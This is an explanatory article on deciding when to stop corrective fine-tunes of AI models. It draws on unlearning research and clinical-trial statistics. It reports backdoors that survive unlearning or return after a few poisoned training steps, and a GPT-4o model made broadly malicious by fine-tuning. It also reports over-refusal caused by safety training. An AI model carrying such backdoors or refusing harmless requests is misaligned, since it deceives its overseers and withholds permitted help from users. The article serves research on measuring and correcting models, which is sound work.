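# When to stop a corrective fine-tune whose target state cannot be observed

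## What a corrective fine-tune is and how stopping can go wrong

A corrective fine-tune is extra training to remove something unwanted from an existing AI model. The target may be memorised text (a novel, somebody's medical details), dangerous knowledge, or a bad habit such as giving harmful advice. Developers use corrective fine-tunes because retraining from scratch without the offending material, though cleaner, costs far too much to repeat for every complaint.

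The *target state* is the condition the developer wants the model to reach. Training moves the model in small steps, and someone has to decide when to stop. The developer cannot measure the target state directly because there is no ideally corrected copy of the model to compare against, so the decision relies on test results as a proxy. Medical statisticians have developed formal rules for a similar decision, whether to stop a clinical trial early. We consider below whether those rules also work for a model in training.

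### Steps, checkpoints and the two kinds of correction

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how probable each next word is after any given text. In one training step, as Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes it, the system processes a batch of examples, adds up the differences between its predictions and the right answers into a single number called the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. *Fine-tuning* continues this procedure on a model that has finished its main training, usually with a much smaller and more specialised dataset. One pass through that dataset is an *epoch*. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the model at one point in training, and developers keep several because they cannot run training backwards.

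Corrective fine-tunes come in two kinds. The first is *unlearning*, which starts from a *forget set*, the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and usually a *retain set*, data on which the model should keep its behaviour. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, defines the goal as a model whose outputs are as close as possible to those of a model retrained without the forget set. Fine-tuning produces approximate unlearning, which *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes from exact unlearning. Exact unlearning requires a result indistinguishable from retraining, while approximate unlearning requires only similar weights or similar behaviour.

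The simplest method of unlearning is *gradient ascent*. Ordinary training raises the probability that the model gives to its training text, and gradient ascent runs this in reverse on the forget set. In symbols, it minimises

L_forget = average over the forget set of log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the text y after the prompt x. The trouble is visible in the logarithm. At a probability of one half, log π is about −0.7; at one in a thousand it is −6.9; at one in a billion, −20.7. It has no floor, so the training always has something left to gain by pushing further, long after the passage has become impossible to extract. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, make the same point: the method has no mechanism of its own for stopping.

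Most practical methods therefore add a second term:

L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

L_retain penalises damage on the retain set. It can be the ordinary training loss on that data, or a measure of how far the model's predictions on it have drifted from the original model's. The coefficient λ weights this penalty relative to the forgetting term. When λ is small, the forgetting term dominates, and raising λ keeps the model closer to the original.

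Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) changes the forget term itself. It multiplies each gradient-ascent update by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the forget text becomes less probable than it was under the original model. With NPO's adjustable constant β set to 0.1, the weight falls to about 0.24 once the text's log probability has dropped by 20. This slows the runaway, but the developer must still decide when the text is forgotten enough.

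The second kind of correction is *safety fine-tuning*, which trains the model on examples of better behaviour. These can be refusals of harmful requests, honest answers in place of false ones, or ordinary benign data. The mathematics is often close to that of unlearning, with one term that teaches the new behaviour and another that preserves the rest of the model's behaviour. The two kinds also overlap. One unlearning method in the survey by Ren and colleagues trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forget set, which is a form of refusal training.

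### Stopping rules, and three ways to fail

A *stopping rule* is a function that takes everything the developer has seen so far and returns either "continue" or "stop". An example is "stop at the first checkpoint with no bad answers in 300 test prompts, or at checkpoint 10 at the latest". The *stop statistic* is the measured quantity the rule uses, which in this example is the number of bad answers. "Stop at the best checkpoint" is not a stopping rule, because nobody can tell which checkpoint is best until the later ones exist.

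Developers can also train for a fixed time and choose among the saved checkpoints afterwards. *ShadowBench* (2026), a test of whether unlearned models have really forgotten, did this with up to three epochs at each of five learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each step). It disqualified checkpoints that still produced the name they should have forgotten and checkpoints whose language had collapsed, some into strings of commas. Developers can go back to an earlier checkpoint, so a run that goes on too long need not ruin the released model. But they still have to decide which checkpoint counts as finished, using imperfect tests.

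That declaration can come too late. *Overshoot* is training past the target state, so that the model changes more than the correction required. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse requests for political persuasion. After four epochs, the rate of unsafe answers on three broader safety benchmarks had dropped from 26.26 to 0.14 per cent, but the model refused 74 per cent of a set of 250 harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, up from 2 per cent before training. A developer whose stop statistic was the unsafe-answer rate would not have detected this rise in refusals.

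Training length was only one cause of over-refusal. It did not rise steadily with each epoch, and in some runs later checkpoints refused fewer harmless prompts while giving more harmful answers. Changing the data also reduced it. In a separate comparison, also at epoch 4, replacing benign examples written by an outside model with ones from the model itself cut over-refusal from 15.2 to 5.2 per cent. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found that the probability of refusing an entirely normal prompt reached about 10 per cent in the early and middle phases of training. Stopping sooner therefore remedies only some excess correction.

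In unlearning, overshoot takes a slightly different form, which *FaLW* (2026) calls over-forgetting. The model gives an erased example a much lower probability than comparable examples it was never trained on. A model that had never been trained on the erased example would give it a probability similar to theirs.

*Collateral capability loss* is damage to abilities that the correction should have left alone. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) reports an extreme case from plain gradient ascent. The loss on the retain set exploded within tens of steps, the score for general usefulness fell to 0.000, and the model produced noise, so it no longer recited the forget set. Less drastic runs are harder to judge, and weaker training can fail by barely changing the model. In *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025), gradient ascent on small image classifiers typically either broke the model or left it near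 its starting point. A model can also lose unrelated skills without overshooting, well before the correction is complete.

The opposite mistake is *premature termination*, stopping before the target state, usually because the stop statistic already looks clean. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) took a version of GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, the main misalignment score, taken over 44 test questions, was 0.1 per cent, because of a single ambiguous answer. A developer with only those questions would have had every reason to stop there. On a wider set of tests, every bad behaviour declined, but some had still not returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

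### An invented run with the truth in view

In real cases like these, nobody knows exactly where the target state was, so it is hard to judge how well a given stopping rule would have worked. An invented example avoids this problem. Suppose a developer is training a model to stop giving a certain kind of dangerous answer, and saves ten checkpoints. The table gives each checkpoint's true rate of bad answers, over all the prompts that matter, and its true capability loss, in points on a test of general ability.

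| Checkpoint | True bad-answer rate (%) | True capability loss (points) | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.1 | No: not yet corrected |
| 2 | 8 | 0.2 | No: not yet corrected |
| 3 | 4 | 0.4 | No: not yet corrected |
| 4 | 2 | 0.6 | No: not yet corrected |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | No: not yet corrected |
| 6 | 0.8 | 1.3 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.5 | 1.8 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.4 | 2.4 | No: too much capability lost |
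| 9 | 0.3 | 3.2 | No: too much capability lost |
| 10 | 0.3 | 4.2 | No: too much capability lost |

The developer has decided in advance to tolerate a bad-answer rate of up to 1 per cent and a capability loss of up to 2 points. Only checkpoints 6 and 7 meet both conditions. The reader can see this but the developer cannot, because the developer has only test results, which vary with the prompts that happen to be in the test. As training continues, the bad-answer rate falls more slowly while the capability loss grows. Going from checkpoint 7 to checkpoint 10 removes two bad answers in every thousand and lowers capability by another 2.4 points.

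### What a clean test proves

Statistics has a standard vocabulary for such decisions, which *P-values*, a review of significance testing, traces to a 1928 paper by the mathematicians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. A test begins with a *null hypothesis*, the claim that stands unless there is strong enough evidence against it. For a corrective fine-tune, the sensible null hypothesis is "not yet corrected", which in the example means a true bad-answer rate of 1 per cent or more. If the null hypothesis were "already corrected", a developer could pass the test by using only a handful of prompts, which would rarely provide enough evidence to reject it.

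A *type I error* is rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. Here that means declaring the correction complete when it is not, which is a *false stop*. A *type II error* is failing to reject the null hypothesis when it is false. Here that means the model has reached the tolerance but the test does not show it, so training continues towards overshoot. *Power* is the probability of avoiding a type II error, that is, of recognising a corrected model. According to *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, researchers conventionally accept a 5 per cent chance of a type I error and a 20 per cent chance of a type II error, which gives a power of 80 per cent. A model developer can choose other figures, and may want a much smaller chance of a false stop if the model can help with weapons.

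Now suppose the developer tests a checkpoint on 300 prompts and gets no bad answers. How low must the true rate be? If the rate were exactly 1 per cent, each prompt would have a 0.99 chance of a good answer, and 300 independent prompts would all come out clean with probability 0.99 to the power 300, which is 0.049. Any higher rate makes a clean sheet less likely still. So a model at or above the 1 per cent tolerance would pass less than 5 per cent of the time, and the developer can put a 95 per cent upper bound of about 1 per cent on the bad-answer rate. (This is a statement about how often the method misleads. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that this particular model is below 1 per cent.)

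In general, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* sets (1 − p)^n equal to α, the accepted chance of error, and solves for the upper bound: p = 1 − α^(1/n). For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound at the 95 per cent level is close to 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule for samples larger than 30 to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. Thirty operations without a complication are compatible with a complication rate of nearly 10 per cent.

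The bound covers the average over the kind of prompt that the developer sampled, and some prompts can fail much more often than that average. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tested two models on 5,694 risky prompts, five times each and then, in a separate run, 150 times each. One of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave no unsafe answer to 4,923 of the prompts in five tries, but it gave at least one to 790 of these (16 per cent) in the longer run. Its overall unsafe rate was nearly the same in both runs, at 7.50 and 7.54 per cent. The short run measured the average well but gave very little information about any single prompt, as the exact formula would predict, since five safe answers leave an upper bound of 45 per cent on a prompt's unsafe rate.

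The clean-sheet test also often rejects acceptable checkpoints. In the invented run, it guards well against false stops, since checkpoint 5, with its true rate of 1.2 per cent, would pass only 2.7 per cent of the time. But checkpoint 6, which is acceptable, would pass only 9 per cent of the time, and checkpoint 7 only 22 per cent. A developer who tested both on fresh prompts would reject both about seven times in ten and keep training until the capability loss was too large.

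A bigger test helps. With 2,000 prompts and up to 12 bad answers allowed, a model exactly at the tolerance would pass about 4 per cent of the time, and checkpoint 7 about 79 per cent. Checkpoint 6 would still pass only 19 per cent of the time, because a bad-answer rate of 0.8 per cent is hard to tell from 1 per cent. These figures are for one test of one checkpoint, and a developer who tests every checkpoint gives an uncorrected model several chances to pass by luck.

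## Why the target state cannot be observed

The developer in the invented run could have added prompts to estimate the bad-answer rate as precisely as the budget allowed. But that precision is little use if the rate is a poor guide to what the developer wants to change, which is usually one of three things. A set of test prompts measures none of them directly.

### Three targets, and what it would take to verify each

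In unlearning, the usual target is a model retrained without the forget set. It is well defined, but training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so retraining gives a distribution of possible models. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, give the standard definition of approximate unlearning in these terms. For every set O of possible models,

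Pr[unlearned model is in O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model is in O] + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. When ε and δ are both zero, the distributions are identical. When ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome is more than about 10.5 per cent likelier under one procedure than under the other. To verify this, a developer would have to retrain many times and compare the results. Researchers can do something close to it with small image classifiers. Georgiev and colleagues compared 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones, and even then they compared only the outputs, because the weights have far too many dimensions. The developer of a large language model cannot afford one retraining, let alone a hundred.

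In safety fine-tuning, the target is more often the absence of a disposition: the model should not give dangerous answers in any context. This is a universal negative, so a single bad answer refutes it but no sample of good answers can prove it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 pieces each. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains some trigger, as sometimes happens after a correction, and one prompt in a million contains it. A random test of 300 prompts would have a 0.0003 probability of including the trigger, and by the rule of three the developer would need about three million prompts for a 95 per cent chance of meeting it at least once. People who search deliberately for failures do better than random sampling, but an unsuccessful search shows only that those people found nothing with the methods they used. Verifying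 the target would take either exhaustive testing or a mathematical proof about the network.

The strictest target is the absence of information from the weights, so that even somebody with a full copy of the model could not recover anything about the forgotten data. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, made this precise. They imagine an attacker who computes any function at all of the weights. Some facts about the forgotten data are easy to guess regardless: if the dataset consists of faces, the forgotten pictures probably show two eyes. Their definition therefore counts only the information that the remaining data do not already supply. It requires that

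KL( P(scrubbed weights | all data) ‖ P(reference weights | retain set only) ) = 0

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and equals zero only when they coincide. If it is zero for the weights, it is zero for everything an attacker could compute from them. For real networks, Golatkar and colleagues could calculate only an upper bound on the information left. After their method had removed 100 face images, the bound was about 3,000 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). After it had removed a whole class from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the bound was more than 370,000. Bounds this loose do not show that information remains, but they cannot verify that it has gone.

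A correction can hit one of these targets exactly and miss another. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 after planting a *backdoor*. They stamped 1 per cent of the training images with a trigger and gave them a false label, so that the classifier learned to produce that label whenever the trigger appeared. They then simulated a defender who found a tenth of the poisoned images and retrained from scratch without them. The trigger still worked 76 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on its type, because the other nine tenths still taught it. Retraining had perfectly unlearned the known images, but the disposition survived. The opposite also happens when a model refuses every dangerous question but still holds the dangerous knowledge.

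### Why total failure on the forget set is the wrong goal

Training until the model gets everything in the forget set wrong can go too far, because a model that never saw those examples may still classify most of them correctly. Golatkar and colleagues tested this by removing 100 images of a single class from a dataset of ten celebrities' faces, and did the same with CIFAR-10. Networks trained on the remaining images misclassified only 15.3 per cent of the removed images in the first case and 19.3 per cent in the second, because they had learned the class from its other members. Their error rates on ordinary test images were not much lower, at 10.3 and 14.6 per cent. An error of 100 per cent was correct only when the researchers removed a whole class, since a network trained without any examples of a class does not learn to predict its label.

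Even these reference figures are somewhat uncertain. The 19.3 per cent is a mean over three runs with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, so an unlearned model with an error of 15 or 23 per cent would look normal.

Going beyond the reference can also reveal what the developer meant to hide. When Golatkar and colleagues tried to make a network forget images by training it on random labels, its predictions on those images became abnormally uncertain, which made them identifiable. In a plain-language account of their work, Georgiev, Park and colleagues give the example of a sentence from Harry Potter: "He made several important telephone calls and shouted a bit more". A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign it a fairly high probability, because it is ordinary English. If a model gave it a probability near zero, a reader could infer that somebody had trained the model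 against it.

### Each data point has its own target

The loss on each item in the forget set should therefore rise only to its value in a retrained model. The developer does not know these values, and different items reach them at different times. Georgiev and colleagues call this the *missing targets* problem.

Even when the average loss is close to its target, individual passages can be far from theirs. Suppose that the original model has a loss of 0.2 on each of two passages, and that unlearning raises both losses by 0.5 per checkpoint. The target for each passage is the loss a retrained model would have, which is 2.5 for the first, a passage of ordinary prose, and 6.0 for the second, which is full of invented names. The first passage reaches its target at about checkpoint 5 and the second at about checkpoint 12. At checkpoint 8 both have a loss of 4.2, close to the targets' average of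 4.25. A developer who knew only that average would stop there, with the first passage 1.7 above its target and the second 1.8 below.

Georgiev and colleagues studied SCRUB, a popular unlearning method that pushes a model's predictions away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set. For individual CIFAR-10 images, they fitted a normal curve to the outputs of retrained models and tracked how plausible the unlearned models' average output was under that curve. For many forgotten images, the plausibility rose and then fell as training pushed the outputs past their targets, and it peaked at different iterations for different images.

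The plot illustrates a finding from *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024), in which Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues observed the same spread in a language model. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 planted ones, including 100 random strings and 100 items of made-up private information. They then unlearned one planted set at a time and, after every epoch, ran a *membership inference attack*, an attempt to tell whether an example was in the training data. If unlearning works perfectly, the attack is right half the time, no better than guessing. For the random strings, the attack was least accurate after two epochs, but by epoch 10 it was as accurate as before unlearning. For the private information, its accuracy was still near 80 per cent after ten epochs. If a forget set contained both kinds of text, the best time to stop for the random strings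 would be far too early for the private information.

These errors are easy to miss because they partly cancel. Against SCRUB on CIFAR-10, an attack that applied one rule to all images was right less than 55 per cent of the time, so the unlearning looked nearly successful. When Hayes and colleagues built a separate rule for each image, the attacker's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. SCRUB's rewinding rule chooses a checkpoint by the average error on the forget set, so it cannot correct for this.

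Shi and Wang (2025), in *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, stated the mismatch as a theorem. With ten epochs and 100 items to forget, a developer who wanted a 95 per cent chance of unlearning every item optimally would need about 3 × 10^99 models. Their formula matches the case in which each item's best epoch is an independent draw from the ten, so that all 100 agree with probability 10^−99. Passages from one novel are not independent, and a developer can usually accept an item that is one epoch off, so the number is less decisive than it looks. But the theorem does rule out optimal unlearning of every item as a workable standard.

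Hayes and colleagues used the random strings to test what happens when the developer does have the targets. They measured the average log probability that each string receives from models that never trained on it. During unlearning, they skipped any string whose log probability had fallen below that average, and they ended the run once they were skipping more than half of the strings. The attack was still right more than 75 per cent of the time. Many strings kept becoming less probable after the training began skipping them, probably because the model was learning to give a low probability to random strings in general.

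Georgiev and colleagues had more success with a different use of the targets. Their *oracle matching* minimises the squared difference between the model's outputs and a retrained model's outputs, so it pulls back any item that goes too far. On CIFAR-10, items still reached their targets at different times but mostly stayed there, so a developer could stop at any point after enough epochs. Because oracle matching needs a retrained model's outputs, Georgiev and colleagues replaced them with predictions from a statistical model of how each training example affects each output, and this worked nearly as well. Fitting that statistical model required retraining their small classifier between 1,000 and 40,000 times. They treat this as a one-time computation shared across many deletion requests, and there are approximations that need less compute but unlearn less well. For a large language model,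 the full version would take thousands of times more compute than the retraining it was supposed to avoid.

### The same data in a different order

So far we have treated the retrained model as a fixed target, however much compute it takes to reach. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) question whether it is fixed in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*. Developers train language models in stages (general text, instructions, safety, mathematics), and two models trained on the same stages in different orders end up with different weights. This raises the question of whether one unlearning procedure can bring both to the same retrained model.

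Yu and colleagues prove a negative answer for gradient ascent in a simple setting, linear regression with more parameters than data points. One model trains on dataset A and then B, the other on B and then A. Each then undergoes gradient ascent on the same forget set of k examples, with inputs X and correct answers y. With step size η, one step changes the weights θ to

θ + (2η/k) Xᵀ(Xθ − y)

Now subtract one model's update from the other's. The answers y cancel, and the difference Δ between the two sets of weights follows

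Δ_t = (I + M)^t Δ_0, where M = (2η/k) XᵀX

In directions that the forget data do not touch, M is zero and the difference stays as it was. In directions that they do touch, every step multiplies the difference by a number greater than 1, like compound interest. From this Yu and colleagues derive a lower bound on d, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on m test points:

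d_t ≥ C(1 + ρ)^(2t), where C = σ²‖PΔ_0‖² / 4m

Here PΔ_0 is the part of the initial difference that lies in the directions of the forget data, ρ is a weighted average of its growth rates per step, and the positive number σ measures how strongly the test points register those directions. The bound applies after some number of steps t₀, because the constant part of the difference can offset the growing part at first.

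Suppose that the developer will accept an average squared difference of up to ε from the retrained model. If both models met that tolerance, they could be at most 4ε apart, by the triangle inequality. Once the bound passes 4ε, at least one of them must have missed. This happens no later than step

t* = log(4ε/C) / (2 log(1 + ρ))

rounded up, or at t₀ if that is later. To take some invented values, let C be 0.001, ρ be 0.05 and ε be 0.01. Then t* is 38. If the developer doubles the tolerance, t* becomes 45, so a target twice as loose buys only seven more steps.

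The theorem is narrower than the paper's title. It covers only linear models, and only methods whose updates use the forget data alone. It also compares the two models after the same number of steps, so the bound rules out a fixed schedule but does not apply to a rule that monitors each model and stops the two at different times. Finally, it assumes one retrained reference for both histories, whereas a developer who knew the original order could reasonably define the target as a model retrained in that order.

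Experiments with language models suggest that the problem extends beyond the linear case. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on four datasets: general instructions, facts about fictitious authors, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They kept the first three in a fixed order and inserted the refusals first, second, third or last. They then made the models unlearn the refusals, the reverse of a safety correction, to study the effect of training history. After one epoch of gradient ascent on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the average log probability of a refusal had fallen by 14.9 when the refusals had come first in training, 7.2 when second, 8.2 when third, and 2.9 when last. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the fall ranged from 7.9 to 0.2.

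Models were nearly always slowest to unlearn what they had learned most recently. Refusals learned last fell the least in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and unlearning method. A developer running a corrective fine-tune often wants to undo the most recent stage of training, and a step count that worked on older material could end the run far too soon. Side effects also varied with the ordering. In the largest Llama and the largest Qwen, the change in accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems differed by more than 20 percentage points between orderings. Initial predictions were also a poor guide to later behavior, since some of the smaller Llamas began with almost identical predictions and diverged within a few steps.

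Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama two differently worded unsafe answers to each of 40 prompts, along with a refusal, in six orders. They then unlearned one of the two wordings. In two of the orders, both wordings became improbable. In the other four, only the targeted wording did, and the model could still readily give the same unsafe answer in other words. A developer who used the probability of the targeted wording alone as the stop statistic would have seen it fall in all six orders.

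### What no output score can prove

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that, if the target is the absence of information from inside the network, no set of output tests is enough to confirm it. This holds even if a developer adds tests with paraphrases, attacks, and comparisons with retrained models where they exist.

The proof is by construction. Let f be the original model, which holds the unwanted information, and let g be any model that passes the tests, perhaps even a retrained one. We can build a third model whose last hidden layer contains the features of f and g side by side. In this model, g's features connect to the output exactly as before, and f's features have a weight of zero. Its output equals g's on every input, so the two models score the same on any test that uses only outputs. But the third model still contains all of f's features, so a *linear probe*, a simple classifier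 trained on a hidden layer to see what it encodes, can recover at least as much from it as from f.

Nobody expects gradient descent to build such a model. The result shows that a model can get a perfect output score while retaining everything it was meant to forget, but not how often this happens. It holds only for classes of models in which one can add hidden features. For a linear model on known features, enough outputs determine the weights. A crude version is easy to produce in any classifier. Deleting the output unit for the class to be forgotten reduces accuracy on that class to zero and leaves every hidden layer unchanged.

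Ordinary unlearning methods can come close to this. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) proves a more limited theorem, that a model can match a retrained model's outputs and still differ from it internally. In a training run reported in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), a network unlearned the airplane class of CIFAR-10 by training on random labels. Its accuracy on airplanes soon dropped to zero, but linear probes could pick out the airplanes from its hidden features throughout the run. A developer using output accuracy as the stop statistic would have stopped early, before the features had changed much.

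The probe should still find some trace of the forgotten data, because a network that has never trained on airplanes learns features from birds and trucks that help to distinguish them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compare each model with a few models retrained without the forgotten data, using different random seeds. Their *ProbeGap* is the difference between a model's probe score at a given layer and the retrained models' average. A score well above the retrained models' range means that the method has hidden the data, and one well below it means that the method has erased more than retraining would. When they removed one CIFAR-10 class, a fresh output layer trained on the retrained models' features could recognise the class 65 to 67 per cent of the time. After one of their edits the figure was zero, which is overshoot. In a separate test with handwritten digits, nearly all of the 14 methods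 they tried cut accuracy on the forgotten digit to 0.6 per cent or less, but no approximate method scored within the retrained models' range on every probe.

ProbeGap is a better measure than output accuracy, but it does not make the target observable. It covers only the probes the researcher chose, and it needs several retrained models, which the developer lacks.

The backdoor experiment shows that hidden information can let a corrected behaviour return after very little training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues edited one layer of the poisoned classifier to remove the directions that distinguished the known poisoned images from clean ones. The trigger's success rate fell to between 1.5 and 7.8 per cent, and the classifier lost at most 0.2 points of accuracy on clean images. Judged by any test of its outputs, the correction was excellent. When they had edited the last layer, however, one training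 step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images raised the success rate to 97, 100 and 76 per cent for the three trigger types. A classifier that had never contained the backdoor stayed at 1 to 2 per cent after the same step. An edit to a middle layer lasted five steps, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues report an overall range of one to ten.

The experiments included no language models, and the trigger came back only because someone trained the model on poisoned images again. If a company keeps its model on its own servers and never fine-tunes it again, dormant features may do no harm, and a low trigger rate at the output may be enough. If it publishes the weights or lets customers fine-tune them, anyone with a few examples could undo the correction.

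### The stop statistic as a surrogate endpoint

Doctors have long used *surrogate endpoints*, which are quantities they can measure quickly, such as blood pressure or tumour size, in place of the outcomes that matter to patients, such as survival. A stop statistic similarly stands in for the unobservable target state of a corrective fine-tune.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the standard warning against relying on a surrogate. People with irregular extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats, and many doctors prescribed them on the assumption that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths. CAST tested this assumption in patients whose extra beats one of the drugs had already suppressed in a trial period. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported the results in *Mortality and Morbidity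 in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. Over an average of ten months, the death rate on the drugs was more than double the rate on placebo, with 63 deaths among 755 patients against 26 among 743.

When can one trust a surrogate? The biostatistician Ross Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed that a test for an effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome. His criteria are:

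1. The treatment affects the surrogate: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S).
2. The treatment affects the true outcome: P(T | Z) ≠ P(T).
3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome: P(T | S) ≠ P(T).
4. Given the surrogate, the treatment carries no further information about the true outcome: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The fourth criterion, the most demanding, requires that the treatment's whole effect on the outcome pass through the surrogate. Extra heartbeats did predict death, so they met the third criterion. But the drugs also affected survival in another way, apparently by causing fatal rhythms, and measuring the reduction in extra heartbeats did not reveal this.

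In a corrective fine-tune, Z is the training method, S the stop statistic and T the target state. Deleting a class's output unit and retraining without the class both reduce accuracy on that class to zero but leave very different hidden layers. The same value of S therefore occurs with different values of T, depending on Z, which violates the fourth criterion. The construction by Bhattacharjee and colleagues extends this failure to every output-based score, at least when T is the absence of information.

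A stop statistic can still be good enough for a particular method and a less exacting target. To test this, researchers need cases where they can observe T. They can retrain small models, or plant a backdoor whose trigger they know, and check whether the statistic reaches its threshold when the correction is complete. The developer then has to assume that the same relationship holds for a larger model and a disposition that nobody planted. Yu and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because changing only the order of earlier training changed whether a fall in one unsafe wording meant a fall in another.

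The same limit applies to any error rate that a stopping rule guarantees. If a rule has a 5 per cent chance of a false stop, that is the chance of wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis it tests, such as "the bad-answer rate on this kind of prompt is at least 1 per cent". How often the rule stops before the model reaches the target state depends on how well the surrogate tracks that state, and changing the statistical boundary cannot fix a poor surrogate.

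## Stopping too late: overshoot and lost capability

In ordinary training, the updates shrink as the model improves, so extra steps change it less and less. With some corrective fine-tuning objectives, the updates stay large however much the model has changed, so a developer with a poor stop statistic has nothing else to end the run.

### Objectives with no natural end

A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct word has probability p, ordinary training pushes its logit up with a force of 1 − p, which shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01 as p rises from 0.5 to 0.99. Gradient ascent on a forget set pushes the logit down with the same force of 1 − p, which grows as p falls. The force reaches 0.999 when p is 0.001, so the push is strongest on words the model has already forgotten.

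Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proposed NPO as a remedy. Let r be the logarithm of the ratio between a text's current probability and its probability under the original model. NPO minimises

L = (2/β) · average over the forget set of log(1 + e^(βr))

and the weight by which it shrinks each gradient-ascent update is

W = 2σ(βr), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

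With β at 0.1, W is about 0.013 when r reaches −50 and about 0.0001 when r reaches −100. A smaller β weakens the brake, and as β approaches 0 the method becomes gradient ascent.

Zhang and colleagues proved how much this slows the drift in logistic regression, a simple two-class model. They measured the distance from the starting weights in the directions of the forget data. After t steps, this distance grows in proportion to t under gradient ascent and to log(1 + ct) under NPO, where c depends on the step size and the number of examples. Between steps 100 and 10,000, it grows a hundredfold under gradient ascent. It never stops growing under NPO either, but it only doubles over those steps if c is 1. The proof assumes that the model has at least as many parameters as there are forget examples, and that those examples barely overlap.

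Zhang and colleagues also tested gradient ascent and NPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with TOFU, a benchmark of 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions and answers each. They measured forgetting by the p-value of a test comparing the unlearned model's outputs with a retrained model's, and counted anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. The null hypothesis is that the unlearned model already matches the retrained one, so a small sample makes it easier to exceed 0.05. When the model had to forget two authors, gradient ascent reached its best p-value at the sixth step and then deteriorated drastically. With 10 or 20 authors, it never reached 0.05. NPO's p-value rose and then stayed level. The researchers found no pattern in the best time to stop gradient ascent.

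*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) estimated the harm done by each step of a 60-step run from the dot product of the unlearning objective's gradient and the gradient of the loss on other data. Under gradient ascent, most of the harm came between steps 20 and 40. Later steps added little, mostly because the objective had levelled off by then.

Wang and colleagues then multiplied each word's contribution to gradient ascent by a power of its own probability, so that the contribution shrinks as the word becomes less likely. They describe this as a form of early stopping. They compared the methods on forgetting 10 TOFU authors, always with a penalty for drifting on other data. Llama 2's general utility score was 0.634 before unlearning, 0.644 after the weighted version, 0.529 after NPO and zero after plain gradient ascent. NPO weights a text by how improbable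 it has become, which is a poor guide to how much harm its removal does, and some of the most damaging examples kept substantial weights.

Training on a bounded objective can also run too long. When Wang and colleagues trained the model to give replacement answers, it forgot only in the early steps. By the end, a score for how much of the forget text the model retained had risen from 0.77 to 0.84, so the training had reinforced the text it was meant to remove.

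NPO did worse still in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine unlearning methods on two models that take both images and text, with settings tuned separately for each method. The models had to forget real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits learned in their main training. NPO came last on both models. It cut Qwen3-VL-8B's score for written answers to text questions from 59.5 to 10.6 on the concepts to be forgotten, and from 59.2 to 11.3 on those to be kept. Gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set came first on one model and second on the other. So a fading weight slows the damage but does not direct the forgetting at the right material.

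### When some loss is unavoidable

Some lost capability results from the correction itself, so no choice of stopping time avoids it. Chew and colleagues prove a result about when this happens. They score the model separately on the target knowledge and on the knowledge it should keep, and call forgetting successful when the target score is at or below a threshold τ.

Suppose first that a fine-tune added the target knowledge. The weights from before that fine-tune meet the threshold, so going back to them removes the knowledge. Chew and colleagues measure lost capability relative to those same weights, so by definition none is lost. A developer may still count a loss, since going back also discards anything useful that the fine-tune taught.

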